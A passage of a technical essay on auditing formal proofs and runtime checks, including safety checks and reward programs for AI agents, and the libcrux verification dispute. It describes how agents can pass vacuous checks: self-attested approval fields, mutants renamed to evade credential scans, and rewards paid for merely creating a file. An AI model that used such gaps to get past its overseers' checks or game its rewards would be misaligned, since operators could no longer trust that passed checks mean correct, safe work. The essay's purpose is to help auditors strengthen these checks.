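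Post2Exe could convert 85% of the benchmark's postconditions, and people reviewed the rest. Post2Exe found 60 incomplete postconditions that had already passed expert review. One was for a function that returns the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. The postcondition didn't rule out other negative positions, so it accepted [−9, −8].

The postcondition should also accept correct outputs, or `ensures false` would get a perfect score. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof assistant Rocq to test whether specifications accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones. The best of six models, all from 2025 or earlier, wrote specifications that passed for 28.05% of the HumanEval problems. But this method relies on a language model to prove that each correct output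 is acceptable. Even with specifications written by experts, the best model completed these proofs for every test on only 30.49% of the problems, so the 28.05% partly reflects difficulty with proofs. Running the postcondition, where possible, avoids this problem, and Spec-Harness reduces it by leaving undecided cases out of its scores.

Silva and colleagues go beyond a finite set of tests. To show that a specification is weak, their tool finds a second program that satisfies it and an input on which the two programs give different results. To show that it is strong, the tool has Dafny prove that the postcondition Q never permits two different outputs for the same valid input x:

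Q(x, y₁) ∧ Q(x, y₂) ⇒ y₁ = y₂

They settled 91.3% of 3,910 methods automatically. In one benchmark's single-method files, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were actually weak.

Weakness in this sense isn't always a fault. When a problem accepts any shortest route, for example, a good specification permits several outputs, so an altered output may still be correct. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that the benchmark sets aside 61 problems whose outputs need a problem-specific judge, and that these have no test suites.

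A strong specification can also be wrong. The postcondition `ensures sent` would count as strong because it permits exactly one output for every input. Testing it against wrong outputs derived from the faulty gateway's own behaviour wouldn't expose the error either, so at least some test cases must come from the requirement. For example, a reviewer could pair an unapproved $50,000 request with the output `sent = true`, and `ensures sent` would fail the test by accepting it.

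### Step 5: Have a person read the final statement

In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) worked with Claude Opus 4.5 to write about 30,000 lines of Lean on the theory of machine learning. Three false statements survived several rounds of the AI's own review before a person found them by constructing counterexamples. One used a rectangle as an upper bound on the area under a curve, which works if the curve only falls but can fail if it rises. Another was false for certain values of its parameters. The third needed a limit on how fast a certain quantity grows, which its assumptions didn't provide.

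Zhang and colleagues describe the danger as a successful proof of a false statement, but in these three cases the AI never completed a proof. It kept leaving `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and proposing ever larger rewrites. They recommend reading every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and rereading it if a `sorry` persists. There is no such warning when a statement is true but too weak, because it is easy to prove, so an easy proof is also a good reason to reread the statement.

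Human reviewers also miss weak specifications. The 60 incomplete postconditions in VeriContest had passed expert review. In a human-labelled benchmark of 218 methods, Silva and colleagues found 19 weak specifications that had been labelled strong.

It therefore makes sense for the person to read last, with the results of the earlier tests at hand. The most useful results are probably concrete outputs that the specification accepts. A reader asked whether a year-old approval for $1,200 should cover a new payment of $50,000 will probably notice the gap in claim E sooner than one asked to check the formula.

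## Auditing safety checks and proofs for AI agents

An AI agent acts through ordinary software, which passes the agent's requests to tools and decides when a task is finished. Developers can prove properties of that software or add checks that run alongside the agent. Either the proofs or the checks can fail to constrain anything, and an agent that keeps trying until a check passes may find what the check misses before a reviewer does.

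### A proof about an agent framework

*Containment Verification*, by Moon and Varshney, contains a proof about PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. A PocketFlow program is a graph in which each node does a piece of work, such as reading a file, and emits an action. The framework then follows the arrow labelled with that action to the next node. The proof, written in Dafny, establishes limits on what the agent can do through the framework, whichever actions it chooses.

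Moon and Varshney havoc the language model by declaring it as a method with no body. In simplified form:

```
method {:extern} GetActionFromLLM(state: State) returns (action: Action)
```

Dafny knows only that the result has type `Action`, which has four variants, so the proof must cover every value of that type.

The theorem draws three conclusions about every state in every trace:

```
every path in read_paths starts with workspace_root
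every tool in tool_calls is in allowed_tools
step_count <= max_steps
```

None of these is true by construction, since a havocked framework could record a call to a forbidden tool.

The proof uses an abstract model, in which the rules hold for any sequence of actions, and a detailed model of the framework. Dafny checks that the two models start in matching states and that each step of the detailed model matches an abstract step with the same action. Every trace of the detailed model therefore has an abstract counterpart, so the rules hold in the detailed model too.

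All this applies only to effects that pass through the typed interface. Moon and Varshney call the assumption that all effects do so "effect exclusivity". If a node can open a network connection directly from Python, the theorem doesn't cover it, so they recommend running the agent in a sandbox as well. The guarantee also depends on how narrow the interface is. If one of the permitted actions is "run this shell command", the proof rules out very little of what the agent could do.

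The rule about paths may also be weak. The path `/workspace/../etc/passwd` starts with `/workspace` but leads outside it, so it would pass an ordinary prefix test unless something resolves the `..` first.

### Hiding the code from the property's author

Language models wrote much of the formal material in a pipeline that starts from a program's source code. Moon and Varshney were concerned that a language model with access to the code would write a property that only restates it. The step that writes the property therefore receives only a description of the interface and a template of the fields the property may use. A later step receives the code and builds the system model, but it can't weaken the property.

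They say this barrier rules out tautological specifications "by construction", which seems too strong. A model that has never seen the code can't copy it, but it could still write a condition that is always true. The pipeline therefore also applies three tests:

1. **Resolution.** The specification must parse and type-check within 30 seconds.
2. **Vacuity.** The pipeline reduces the proof's supporting invariant to a basic condition that the data are well formed, and empties the proofs of the lemmas. Verification must now fail.
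3. **Discrimination.** A language model puts a plausible modelling mistake into the proof file. Verification must fail again.

The last two tests alter only the proof file. They show that the proof depends on its invariant and can detect at least one mistake, but they don't test the three safety conclusions separately.

### A predicate about an empty list

Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline on two programs, with and without the barrier. The first program, an agent that reads files, suited the template well. Without the barrier, the specification picked up a few details from the code, such as line numbers in comments, but still constrained the framework.

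The second program was an agent that retrieves documents to answer questions. It adds each document it reads to a list called `docs_read`, and it may read only the documents in `allowed_docs`. The template has neither field. The closest it has are `tool_calls` and `allowed_tools`, and the two runs handled the mismatch differently:

```
with the barrier:     reading a document adds an entry to tool_calls,
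                      and the entry must be in allowed_tools
without the barrier:  no step ever changes tool_calls
```

In the version without the barrier, `tool_calls` is empty in every reachable state, so the conclusion that every tool in `tool_calls` is in `allowed_tools` is vacuously true. No other part of the property restricts which documents the agent reads. The model's comment that this program had no tool allowlist was accurate, but the proof no longer covered the one step that needed protection.

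Both versions passed all three tests because the tests target the proof's invariant, which was sound in both. The empty list affected only one of the conclusions drawn from that invariant.

Moon and Varshney propose an additional "template-fitness" check, which would require every safety conclusion to be "reachable-non-empty" before the final verification. For this program, some reachable state would need at least one entry in `tool_calls`. A reviewer can approximate the check by trying to prove that `tool_calls` is always empty. If the proof succeeds, the conclusion about tools is vacuous.

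This check would accept the version with the barrier, but someone still has to confirm that `tool_calls` and `allowed_tools` stand for `docs_read` and `allowed_docs`. If an operator took the names literally and filled `allowed_tools` with tools, the theorem would no longer describe which documents the agent may read. The comparison has only four runs, so it shows that a model can leave a field unused like this, but not how often that happens.

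### Checks that pass when their subject is missing

Most agent software relies on runtime checks rather than proofs. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' framework, an agent attempts a task and a separate program checks the result. If the check fails, the agent tries again, up to a fixed limit. The agent can't edit the check, and the framework ignores the agent's own claim to have finished. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that a task ends as "done" only if its check passed, so the value of "done" depends on the quality of the check.

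A check is vacuous if it passes when the thing it checks is absent or empty. For example, one check accepted an empty ledger. The task instructions told the agent not to delete rows, but nothing enforced this.

Another check was supposed to catch invented legal citations, a problem that has led courts to sanction lawyers. It had a reference file of known reporters, the published series in which court decisions appear. The check worked in three steps:

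1. Build a search pattern from the reporter abbreviations in the reference file.
2. Find every citation in the document that matches the pattern.
3. Compare each match with the reference file.

Bhardwaj and colleagues gave the citation check an invented case, "Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100", and it passed. The check's pattern matched only citations to reporters listed in the file, and F.3d, though a real series, was evidently not listed. The check therefore found no citations, and so no invalid ones. Fabricated citations are especially likely to name a reporter missing from the file, so the check was weakest on the citations people most needed it to catch. A better design would look for anything shaped like a citation and send the ones it can't identify to a person.

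The same fault occurs in ordinary tests, where it takes two common forms:

```
for tool in tools:
    assert is_safe(tool)

unsafe = [tool for tool in tools if not is_safe(tool)]
assert unsafe == []
```

A test that checks every tool in `tools` can be written in two forms, and both pass if `tools` is empty. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 14 such tests in their own code. When they disabled the code that registers tools, three security tests still passed, including one that asserts no tool accepts a file path. Their first scanner for these tests detected only one of the two forms, even though they had just defined the problem.

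The fix is to require that the items being checked exist. The repaired ledger check requires every transaction on a list of the originals to be present. This is better than requiring a non-empty ledger because it also catches an agent that deletes only the rows that would fail the check.

### Checks that let the subject supply the answer

A check can also fail because it relies on information from the thing it checks. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this self-attestation. A check that applies a criterion Q to a value f(s) obtained from its subject s is self-attested if s can set f(s) regardless of the facts.

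For example, the payment gateway might check for `approved: true` in the agent's own request, but the agent could write that into any request. The check correctly fails when the field is missing, so a test that deletes the field wouldn't reveal the problem. The gateway needs to look up the approval in records that the agent can't change.

Two commercial AI agents found three cases in Bhardwaj and colleagues' framework during an audit before a release:

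- Every passing check had to give a reason, and the framework called `detail.strip()` to see whether the reason was blank. In Python, an object can define its own `strip`. A blank reason whose `strip` returned "looks-fine" was accepted. Calling `str.strip(detail)` avoids this, because the object can't override it.
- The framework recorded which check had made each decision, but it read the name from the check itself, which could supply a false one. It now uses the name it already had.
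- A test of an installer used a stand-in for Python that accepted every installation. Many real systems refuse that kind of installation, so the test passed while the installer failed for users.

The third case is probably the easiest to repeat by accident, since people write stand-ins to make tests run smoothly. A stand-in should reject whatever the real system rejects.

### How a false-accept rate went from zero to 23.3%

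The false-accept rate of a check is the share of faulty work it accepts, and its false-reject rate is the share of correct work it rejects. Reports should include both, because a check that rejects everything has a false-accept rate of zero.

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured these rates by altering finished work that a check had accepted. They labelled each altered version, or mutant, faulty or correct before running the check. A program produced 171 faulty mutants without access to the checks. Five AI agents wrote another 38 after seeing what each task was for, but not how its check worked. One of the agents' mutants kept the heading of a contract clause and negated the obligation beneath it. Another renamed `password` to `passwd` to get past a search for exposed credentials.

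The 47 defects they found fall into four groups:

| Defect | Number |
|---|---|
| Accepted faulty work | 20 |
| Still accepted faulty work after a partial repair | 14 |
| Reported that it couldn't run when it should have rejected the work | 11 |
| Rejected correct work | 2 |

Bhardwaj and colleagues describe all 47 as vacuous, but that doesn't seem to fit the last row, because a check that rejects correct work is too strict. The second row may also include checks from the first, so there could be fewer than 47 separate faulty checks.

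After the repairs, the checks accepted none of the 209 faulty mutants, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate was 1.8%. But the same mutants had guided the repairs, so the result mainly showed that this test set could reveal no more faults in the checks.

The set was also less varied than its size suggests. The program made 171 mutants, three for each of 57 tasks, by emptying a file, filling it with spaces, or replacing its contents with filler text. All three changes destroy the whole file, so even a check that only looks for the right headings will reject them.

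Bhardwaj and colleagues then tested the unchanged checks on a new set of faults that keep a file's structure but remove its content. A document keeps its headings but has no text under them, and a program keeps its functions but they do nothing.

| | Original faults, after repairs | New faults |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty mutants accepted | 0 of 209 | 14 of 60 |
| False-accept rate | 0% | 23.3% |
| 95% interval | 0% to 1.8% | 14.4% to 35.4% |
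| Correct mutants rejected | 0 of 62 | 0 of 35 |

One check accepted a data processing agreement that had all the required headings but no clauses. Bhardwaj and colleagues had already repaired this fault in a check on operating manuals, but they hadn't looked for it in three similar checks.

The 23.3% is approximate. At first, the checks appeared to accept 21 of 67 faulty mutants, but a review found that seven of the 21 weren't faulty. For example, one task required that no test contain a fixed delay, and emptying the tests had removed the delays. The review reportedly covered only the mutants that the checks had accepted. Any of the other 46 that weren't faulty are still in the total, and removing them would raise the rate.

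They also measured only their own catalogue of 69 tasks, and they wrote both the tasks and the checks, so the results don't show how common such faults are in other agent software. The 23.3% figure also doesn't estimate how often these checks would accept bad work from a real agent, because that depends on the mistakes agents make. The results do show that checks can score perfectly on one set of faults and poorly on another.

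Retries increase the chance that a check accepts faulty work. If an agent submits four faulty attempts and the check accepts each with probability 23.3%, at least one gets through about 65% of the time. This assumes that the attempts are independent, but an agent that repeats the same mistake may get the same verdict each time.

A second check can help, even an unreliable one such as a language model's opinion. If the work must pass both checks, the second can't add false accepts, although it may reject more correct work. If passing either check is enough, the second can't add false rejections, but an easily fooled model may accept incorrect work that the stricter check would have rejected.

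### Rewards for a file that merely exists

In reinforcement learning, a check of this kind determines what the agent learns. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes 32,112 training tasks for agents that operate a computer through its screen. For each task, one AI agent prepares the starting state and a correctly finished state. A second agent writes the reward program without seeing the first agent's scripts. The program must give 0 for the starting state and 1 for the finished one.

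This requirement rules out a program that always returns the same score, but it doesn't rule out the following one for a task such as "export the report as a PDF":

```
if exists("report.pdf"): reward = 1
else: reward = 0
```

A reward program that checks only whether a file exists scores both the start and end states correctly, because the file is missing at the start and present at the end. But an agent could earn the full reward by creating an empty file with that name. Wang and colleagues therefore scan every reward program for forbidden patterns, including points for a file's existence alone, constant success scores, and points awarded after a comment that merely states that something is correct.

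A scan for known patterns will miss close variants. Wang and colleagues' own sample program awards a quarter of the points if a certain message has changed, without checking the new text. They acknowledge that overly loose checks may remain. To find some of them, they have an AI agent attempt each task, then compare the reward with another model's judgment of the final screen. It would also be easy to add a third test state with an empty `report.pdf` and require a score of 0.

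### Agent policies that permit everything or nothing

Some checks on agents are simple enough for a solver to analyse completely. Cedar is a language for access rules that AWS uses to control which tools an agent may call. A request goes through only if at least one `permit` rule matches it and no `forbid` rule does. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives examples of faulty rules, which in simplified form are:

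```
permit refund    when tier == "Gold" and tier == "Platinum"     -- never permits
permit discount  when quantity >= 100 or quantity < 100         -- always permits

permit refund    when tier == "Gold" and amount < 100           -- has no effect, because
forbid refund    when tier in ["Gold", "Platinum"]
                      and amount < 500                          -- this overrides it
```

The first rule was meant to say "or". Since Cedar refuses requests by default, that mistake blocks legitimate refunds but doesn't let anything through. The second rule is more dangerous because it removes a restriction. A `forbid` rule with contradictory conditions would be just as bad, since it would never block anything.

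*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes a tool that checks whether a policy denies everything by using a solver to look for a request that the policy would allow. If there is none, the policy denies everything. Otherwise the tool returns the request it found, such as a user called Alice taking a beginners' course. Torlak used Lean to prove five analyses of this kind correct. On eight sample applications, each query took less than 60 milliseconds to generate and solve, and the analyses found possible mistakes in three applications.

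The tools can also compare two versions of a policy. In one of AWS's examples, a rule excludes limited-edition products from a bulk discount. Somebody then adds a condition so that the rule applies only to orders of more than 200 items. This narrows the exclusion, so an order of 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. The analysis reports that the new policy is more permissive, even though the added condition makes it look stricter.

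According to AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, the open-source version also finds `permit` rules that are redundant because another rule already allows the same requests. AWS's *Policy create and update* describes a setting that analyses a new rule together with all the existing ones and rejects it if the analysis returns any findings.

These analyses cover every possible request, which no set of tests can do, but they check only the property specified. For example, a rule that permits a discount when `quantity >= 0` would permit every order in practice, but a check for rules that always permit would probably not flag it, because the solver's possible inputs include quantities like −5, which the rule doesn't permit. AWS notes that the customer's tier comes from a login token that the model can't alter, while the order quantity comes from the model's own request. A solver treats both as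 arbitrary inputs, so it won't show that a rule relies on a value the agent supplies.

### A procedure for runtime checks

The following steps use the gateway's check for an approval as an example.

1. **Show that it can fire.** Request an unapproved payment of $50,000 and confirm that the gateway refuses it. Then disable the check and confirm that a test fails. All 69 of Bhardwaj and colleagues' tasks declared a time limit, but the framework compared it with the clock only between attempts. One task with a limit of 120 seconds ran a single attempt for more than 300.
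2. **Delete its subject.** Remove the approval record, then empty it, then keep its fields and blank out their values. The gateway should refuse the payment each time.
3. **Trace each value to its source.** If the agent can write the approval field, an attacker who controls the agent can too.
4. **Inject faults that the check's author hasn't seen.** Somebody else should write them from the purpose of the check, without reading its code, and label each one before running it. They should include some correct payments as well. Nobody should repair the check until the results are recorded, and any fault that leads to a repair is no longer useful for measuring the rate.
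5. **Report the false-accept rate with an interval.** List the false-reject rate separately, along with any cases where the check gave no verdict.

Missing verdicts can badly distort the result. At one stage, 84 of Bhardwaj and colleagues' 233 mechanical mutants were recorded as "could not run" and left out of the calculation, which made the false-accept rate for the remaining mutants look perfect.

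For the interval, they use Wilson's formula. If a check accepts a share p of n faulty cases, the 95% interval is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),  with z = 1.96

If the check accepts none of the n cases, the upper bound simplifies to about 3.84/(n + 3.84). That is 16% after 20 cases and 3.7% after 100, and reaching 1% takes 381 cases. A team that keeps adding cases and looking at the result needs a wider interval, because each look is another chance to stop when the result happens to look good. On one of Bhardwaj and colleagues' data sets, allowing for repeated looks raised the upper bound from 6.6% to 19.2%.

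The formula treats the cases as independent samples of the faults that matter. Emptying 57 different files is closer to repeating one test 57 times, which is how a measured rate of 23.3% could follow an interval that ended at 1.8%. Reporting the results separately for each kind of fault is therefore better, because readers can then see which kinds nobody has tried.

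## Judging whether a real property supports the safety claim

Claim E, that every large payment has an approval on record, passes the earlier checks for empty claims. Suppose the vendor advertises the gateway as "formally verified: the agent is financially safe". A reviewer has to work out which part of that statement, if any, the proof supports.

### What the conclusion needs besides the proof

Let D be the set of traces that the deployed system can produce, described in the same terms as the model, and let B be the set of traces that contain the harm. The safety claim is that D and B have no trace in common. It follows from three statements:

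```
D ⊆ M ∩ H       the deployed system fits the model and the assumptions
M ∩ H ⊆ P       the verification claim
P ∩ B = ∅       the property excludes the harm
```

The proof establishes only the middle line. Somebody has to argue for the other two, usually with tests, inspection and knowledge of the business.

**Does the property exclude the harm in question?** "Financially safe" is too vague to compare with a formula, so the reviewer should first list the ways the agent could cost its owner money.

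| What could go wrong | Does claim E rule it out? |
|---|---|
| A $50,000 payment with no approval on record | Yes, if it goes through the gateway |
| A $50,000 payment under an old approval for $1,200 | No |
| Sixty payments of $900 | No, each is below the limit |
| An approved payment to a fraudster | No, the model doesn't record who gets the money |
| Late fees on bills that the gateway refused to pay | No, a gateway that refuses everything satisfies claim E |
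| A two-year contract that the agent accepts by email | No, accepting it isn't a payment |

The fraudster case is a different kind of gap from the sixty small payments. A trace in the gateway's model lists only actions and approval bits, so a payment to the right supplier looks the same as a payment to a fraudster. The set B can't be expressed in this model, so strengthening the property wouldn't help until someone adds the payee to the model.

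**Does the model match the deployed system?** The gateway model handles one request at a time. Suppose the real gateway runs on two servers that share the approval bit, and the agent sends two large requests at once. Both servers read the bit as 1. The first server pays and clears the bit, and the second then pays with the bit at 0. The deployed system violates claim E, although the proof still holds for the model.

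Real tools have mismatches like this. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) examines hax, which translates programs from Rust into the proof language F\*. In the translated program, an addition that overflows stops the program, as it does in Rust's debug builds. In release builds, which are what users normally run, the number silently wraps around. If a caller breaks a function's precondition, the proof therefore leads one to expect a crash, while the real program may carry on with a wrong number. (If every caller respects the precondition, the difference does no harm.)

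The same post describes a model that leaves out too much. The cipher ChaCha20 rotates numbers by 16, 12, 8 and 7 bits, but hax's proof library declared rotation without defining what it computes, so a faulty version that rotates by 15, 11, 7 and 6 bits would also verify.

To look for mismatches, the reviewer can list the model's simplifications and ask how each could fail in production. The reviewer can also check whether the model could have produced the deployed gateway's logs. A single log entry that the model can't reproduce refutes D ⊆ M ∩ H, though matching entries can't prove it, however many there are.

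**Would the safety argument weaken if the proof were removed?** The reviewer writes out the vendor's argument and crosses out the proof. Suppose the vendor argues that the agent can't lose more than $500 because it pays with a prepaid card that holds $500, the bank refuses any charge above the balance, and the gateway is formally verified. The card and the bank already limit the loss to $500, so the argument is just as strong without the verification.

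Now suppose the agent has access to a large account, but only through the gateway, and managers read what they approve. The safety argument concludes that nobody can move more than $1,000 at once unless a manager has approved something. If the reviewer crosses out the proof of claim E, the only support left for this conclusion is whatever tests the vendor ran, so the proof does contribute. Crossing out claim A, that the risk score lies between 0 and 1, changes neither argument.

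The proof may still be worth keeping even if the safety argument holds without it, since the bank might raise the card's limit one day. But the vendor shouldn't attribute to the proof any confidence that comes from the card's limit.

### The libcrux dispute

A public argument about libcrux, a cryptographic library written in Rust, shows how far apart people can be on what "verified" covers. Its makers at the company Cryspen have used hax to verify parts of it. (According to Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026), the company moved its cryptographic engineering to a spin-off called CE Labs in June 2026, which is why recent versions of the criticism use that name.)

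*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine, a byte-order error, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

**An error in unverified code.** ML-DSA is a standard for digital signatures. A signature contains a list of numbers, and the program that verifies it must reject the signature if any of them is too large. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) reports that libcrux used the wrong limit. For the smallest version of ML-DSA, the figures are:

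```
largest number the decoder can produce    131,072
correct limit                             130,994
limit in libcrux                          262,066
```

Like claim A, the check was true by construction and could never reject anything, because the decoder had already kept every number far below the limit. A malicious signer could therefore produce signatures that libcrux accepted and other software rejected. The error dated from January 2025, and the project merged a fix on 4 March 2026.

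The library hpke-rs had a similar fault. Each encrypted message needs a number that never repeats, and the library derived it from a 32-bit counter. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) explains that the code checked this counter against a limit that no 32-bit number can reach. In release builds, the counter would so return to 0 after about 4.3 billion messages, which could let an attacker read or forge messages. RustSec's advisory *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and lists version 0.6.0 as fixed. At a thousand messages a second in one session, the counter would take about 50 days to return to 0, so probably few applications have come close.

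**An error in a specification.** ML-KEM is a standard for agreeing on secret keys. It compresses numbers to d bits and later expands them again, which requires a division by 2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round is to add half the divisor first and then round down. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) found that the formal specification added the wrong constant:

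```
standard:        (3329·x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d
specification:   (3329·x + 1664)    / 2^d
```

The number 1,664 is correct for compression, where the divisor is 3,329, but someone apparently used it in both formulas. With d = 1 and x = 0, the standard gives 0 and the specification gives 832. The two disagree on every input for four of the five values of d that ML-KEM uses. For d = 11, they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs, although the post says they disagree on every input for all five values.

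The running code followed the standard, so an attempt to prove that it met this specification should have failed and revealed the error. That didn't happen because the build accepted the relevant module's proofs without checking them. The project's status page nevertheless listed the module as verified.

Cryspen's chief research scientist replied for the company. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) argues that the guarantees cover only the verified modules and that everyone must still test and review the rest. He lists what else users have to trust, including the compiler and the proof tools. His best evidence is HACL\*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source code. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. He writes that in libcrux,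 "so far, no bugs have been found in the verified code."

Bhargavan published this reply on 12 February 2026, a week after the first version of Kobeissi's paper and more than four months before its latest revision, on 25 June. The reply doesn't address any of the four specification and proof errors, because Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, reported them afterwards, three in response to the reply and the fourth on 19 February. As of October 2026, the titles and summaries of later posts on Cryspen's blog don't address them either.

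The developers changed some practices. Cryspen's *Security Policy* promises an advisory for every release with bug fixes from February 2026, and the current libcrux documentation labels each part of the library with its verification status. Cryspen's *hax 0.4* (2026) introduces a different translation route, based on a tool called Aeneas. Symbolic Software had named Aeneas as a way to close two of the gaps in hax, though Cryspen doesn't present the change as a response.

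None of the four specification and proof errors made the running code produce a wrong result, so the narrow reading of Bhargavan's sentence may well be true. But Bhargavan also writes that every proposed change "must reverify all the code before being merged". Symbolic Software reports that the build skips the proofs of slow modules by default, and that no script or automated build in the repository turns them back on. One of those modules contained a lemma that 12-bit numbers fit in a single bit. If Symbolic Software's search was thorough, some modules listed as verified had proofs that no automated build ever checked, which is a more serious problem than one wrong constant.

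Symbolic Software, which sells cryptographic audits, overstates some of its conclusions. For instance, it calls the axioms for ML-DSA's fastest code "provably false" because the specification defines multiplication of x and y as x·x. But the solver uses separate axioms instead of that definition. These describe ordinary multiplication, which is what the processor does, so the proofs may be right about the hardware.

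Another complaint is that hax gives a `while` loop a default termination measure of 0, which cannot decrease at each step as a termination measure must. A tutorial on the page for hax 0.4 shows that, in an earlier Lean version, the proof fails until the engineer supplies a proper measure. This failure is safe as long as somebody runs the proof.

Kobeissi also compared libcrux with the verified parts of AWS's cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how well they documented the verification boundary and whether their automated builds ran the proofs. A buyer can ask about these two practices, and a build log showing that a particular module's proof succeeded is better evidence than a status page.

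### Faults in other verified systems

This pattern is older than libcrux. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which coordinate several computers and came with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
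| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

Some of these bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. One specification bug was that IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to execute each request only once. Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the verified protocols themselves, which are notoriously hard to get right, so the proofs were useful.

About 69% of the bugs were outside the proofs in both this study and Kobeissi's. The match is probably a coincidence, since neither study sampled code at random. Still, finding most of the bugs outside the proofs suggests that a reviewer with one day should start with the connecting code. For the gateway, that means the parser that reads the agent's request, the database that stores approvals and the call to the bank.

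Errors inside a proof can also be dangerous. *Who Verifies the Verifiers?* (Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl, 2025) examined verified software for zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. The original team, which included Pereira, had claimed that nobody could prove a false statement and that the secret stayed hidden. Both guarantees failed, because the proof of the first contained an error that allowed an attack, and the formal definition behind the second was too weak to rule out the other party recovering the secret. Unlike the specification errors in libcrux, these faults left the running software open to attack.

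### Can the properties that matter be stated?

Everyone in the libcrux dispute agrees on what the code should do, because a published standard defines it. No comparable standard defines "safe" for an AI system, and researchers disagree about how much this limits formal proofs.

The optimists' programme is called guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes its three components. A world model predicts how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that others can check. The argument for this approach is strongest when an AI might behave well in tests but badly elsewhere. If a proof about a gateway assumes nothing about how the agent behaves, it holds whatever the agent is trying to do, a guarantee that no set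 of tests can give.

Such proofs used to be too expensive for most software, but AI has changed this. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, a system that verified curve25519-dalek, a library that Signal uses, without changing the code that runs. This took 11.4 hours and $466.99 in recorded model costs. CryptoProver also verified a previously unverified implementation of ChaCha20. Some work applies to agents directly, such as the PocketFlow proof, which assumes that all the agent's effects pass through the framework.

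Dickson (2024) argues the opposing case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A proof is about symbols, so it protects people only as far as the symbols describe the world. The most feared harms, such as an engineered disease, depend on human bodies and societies, and nobody has a model of either precise enough for proofs. Even with such a model, proofs would need real-world measurements that nobody can take. On this view, researchers will prove narrower properties of software instead, and people may mistake these for the guarantees they wanted.

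Advocates can reply that a specification can forbid far more than necessary instead of defining harm exactly. A DNA synthesis machine could refuse every sequence that isn't on an approved list, and proving that it does so wouldn't require a model of the human body. Engineers also certify bridges using approximate models and a margin for error.

Dickson's side has a good answer to the example of the list. Somebody still has to decide which sequences belong on it, and if they approve a dangerous one, the machine will make it without violating anything. Similarly, claim E still holds if a manager approves a fraudulent invoice.

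How much this matters depends on the harm. Money is a favourable case because the loss can be measured in payments, which the gateway can add up. One possible property is "the gateway sends at most $5,000 in any 24 hours". If all payments go through the gateway and nobody notices a problem for three days, the owner loses at most $15,000 in payments, even if every approval was a mistake. This property is much closer to "financially safe" than claim E and no harder to state. No such number exists for an agent that might persuade people to do something harmful, so it seems right to test any proposed proof about such an agent against Dickson's objection.

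Work since 2025 has strengthened the advocates' case more on cost than on specifications. People gave CryptoProver its top-level contracts and a library of facts to treat as true. In the VeriContest tests, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code far more often than adequate specifications. In libcrux, specialists got a formula wrong even though the standard they were copying contained the correct one.

### A reporting form

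Most of these questions are easier to answer if a vendor reports each claim in a fixed form. The table shows the completed form for claims A and E, using the small gateway program and the faults from the earlier mutation test.

| | Claim A | Claim E |
|---|---|---|
| Exact property in words | The sigmoid of any real number lies between 0 and 1 | Whenever the gateway sends more than $1,000, the approval bit is 1 |
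| Assumptions | The code applies the sigmoid, and the model's output is a real number | The gateway handles one request at a time, and only a manager can set the bit |
| Verification boundary | Proved: the formula. Trusted: the scoring model, floating-point arithmetic and everything that uses the score | Proved: the model of the gateway's logic. Trusted: the deployed code's match with that model, the parser, the approval database, the bank connection and the verifier |
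| Witness | Not applicable, because the property has no trigger | A manager approves $1,200 for a supplier, and the gateway pays it |
| Faults rejected | Sigmoid removed | Approval test deleted; limit raised to $10,000 |
| Faults missed | All three payment faults in the test | One approval reused for later payments |
| Conclusion supported | The score stays in its range while the sigmoid is in place. This has no bearing on payments | The gateway sends no single payment above $1,000 unless some approval is on record |

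The vendor should fill in the last row using only terms that appear in the rows above. "Financially safe" fails this test for claim E, because nothing in the property or the assumptions limits total losses or identifies the payee. To keep the phrase, the vendor would need further evidence, such as a daily spending cap and an audit showing that the agent has no other route to the bank.

Vendors will be more tempted to leave the "faults missed" row blank than any other. An empty cell could mean that the property caught every fault or that the vendor did little testing, so the form should include the full list of faults tested. For claim E, an attached trace in which the gateway refuses an unapproved payment of $50,000 would also be useful, since the witness in the table shows only that the gateway can pay.

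### How aviation handles the same questions

Makers of aircraft software have had rules for this since 2011. DO-178C is the main standard for software on board aircraft, and its supplement DO-333 sets out what a manufacturer must show when formal analysis replaces some of the usual reviews and tests. Its requirements overlap with the form as follows:

| Reporting form | DO-333 |
|---|---|
| Exact property in words | The manufacturer shows that each formal statement correctly expresses the original requirement |
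| Assumptions | The manufacturer describes and justifies every assumption |
| Verification boundary | If the proof is about source code, the manufacturer shows that the property still holds for the compiled program, and some tests on the real hardware remain compulsory |
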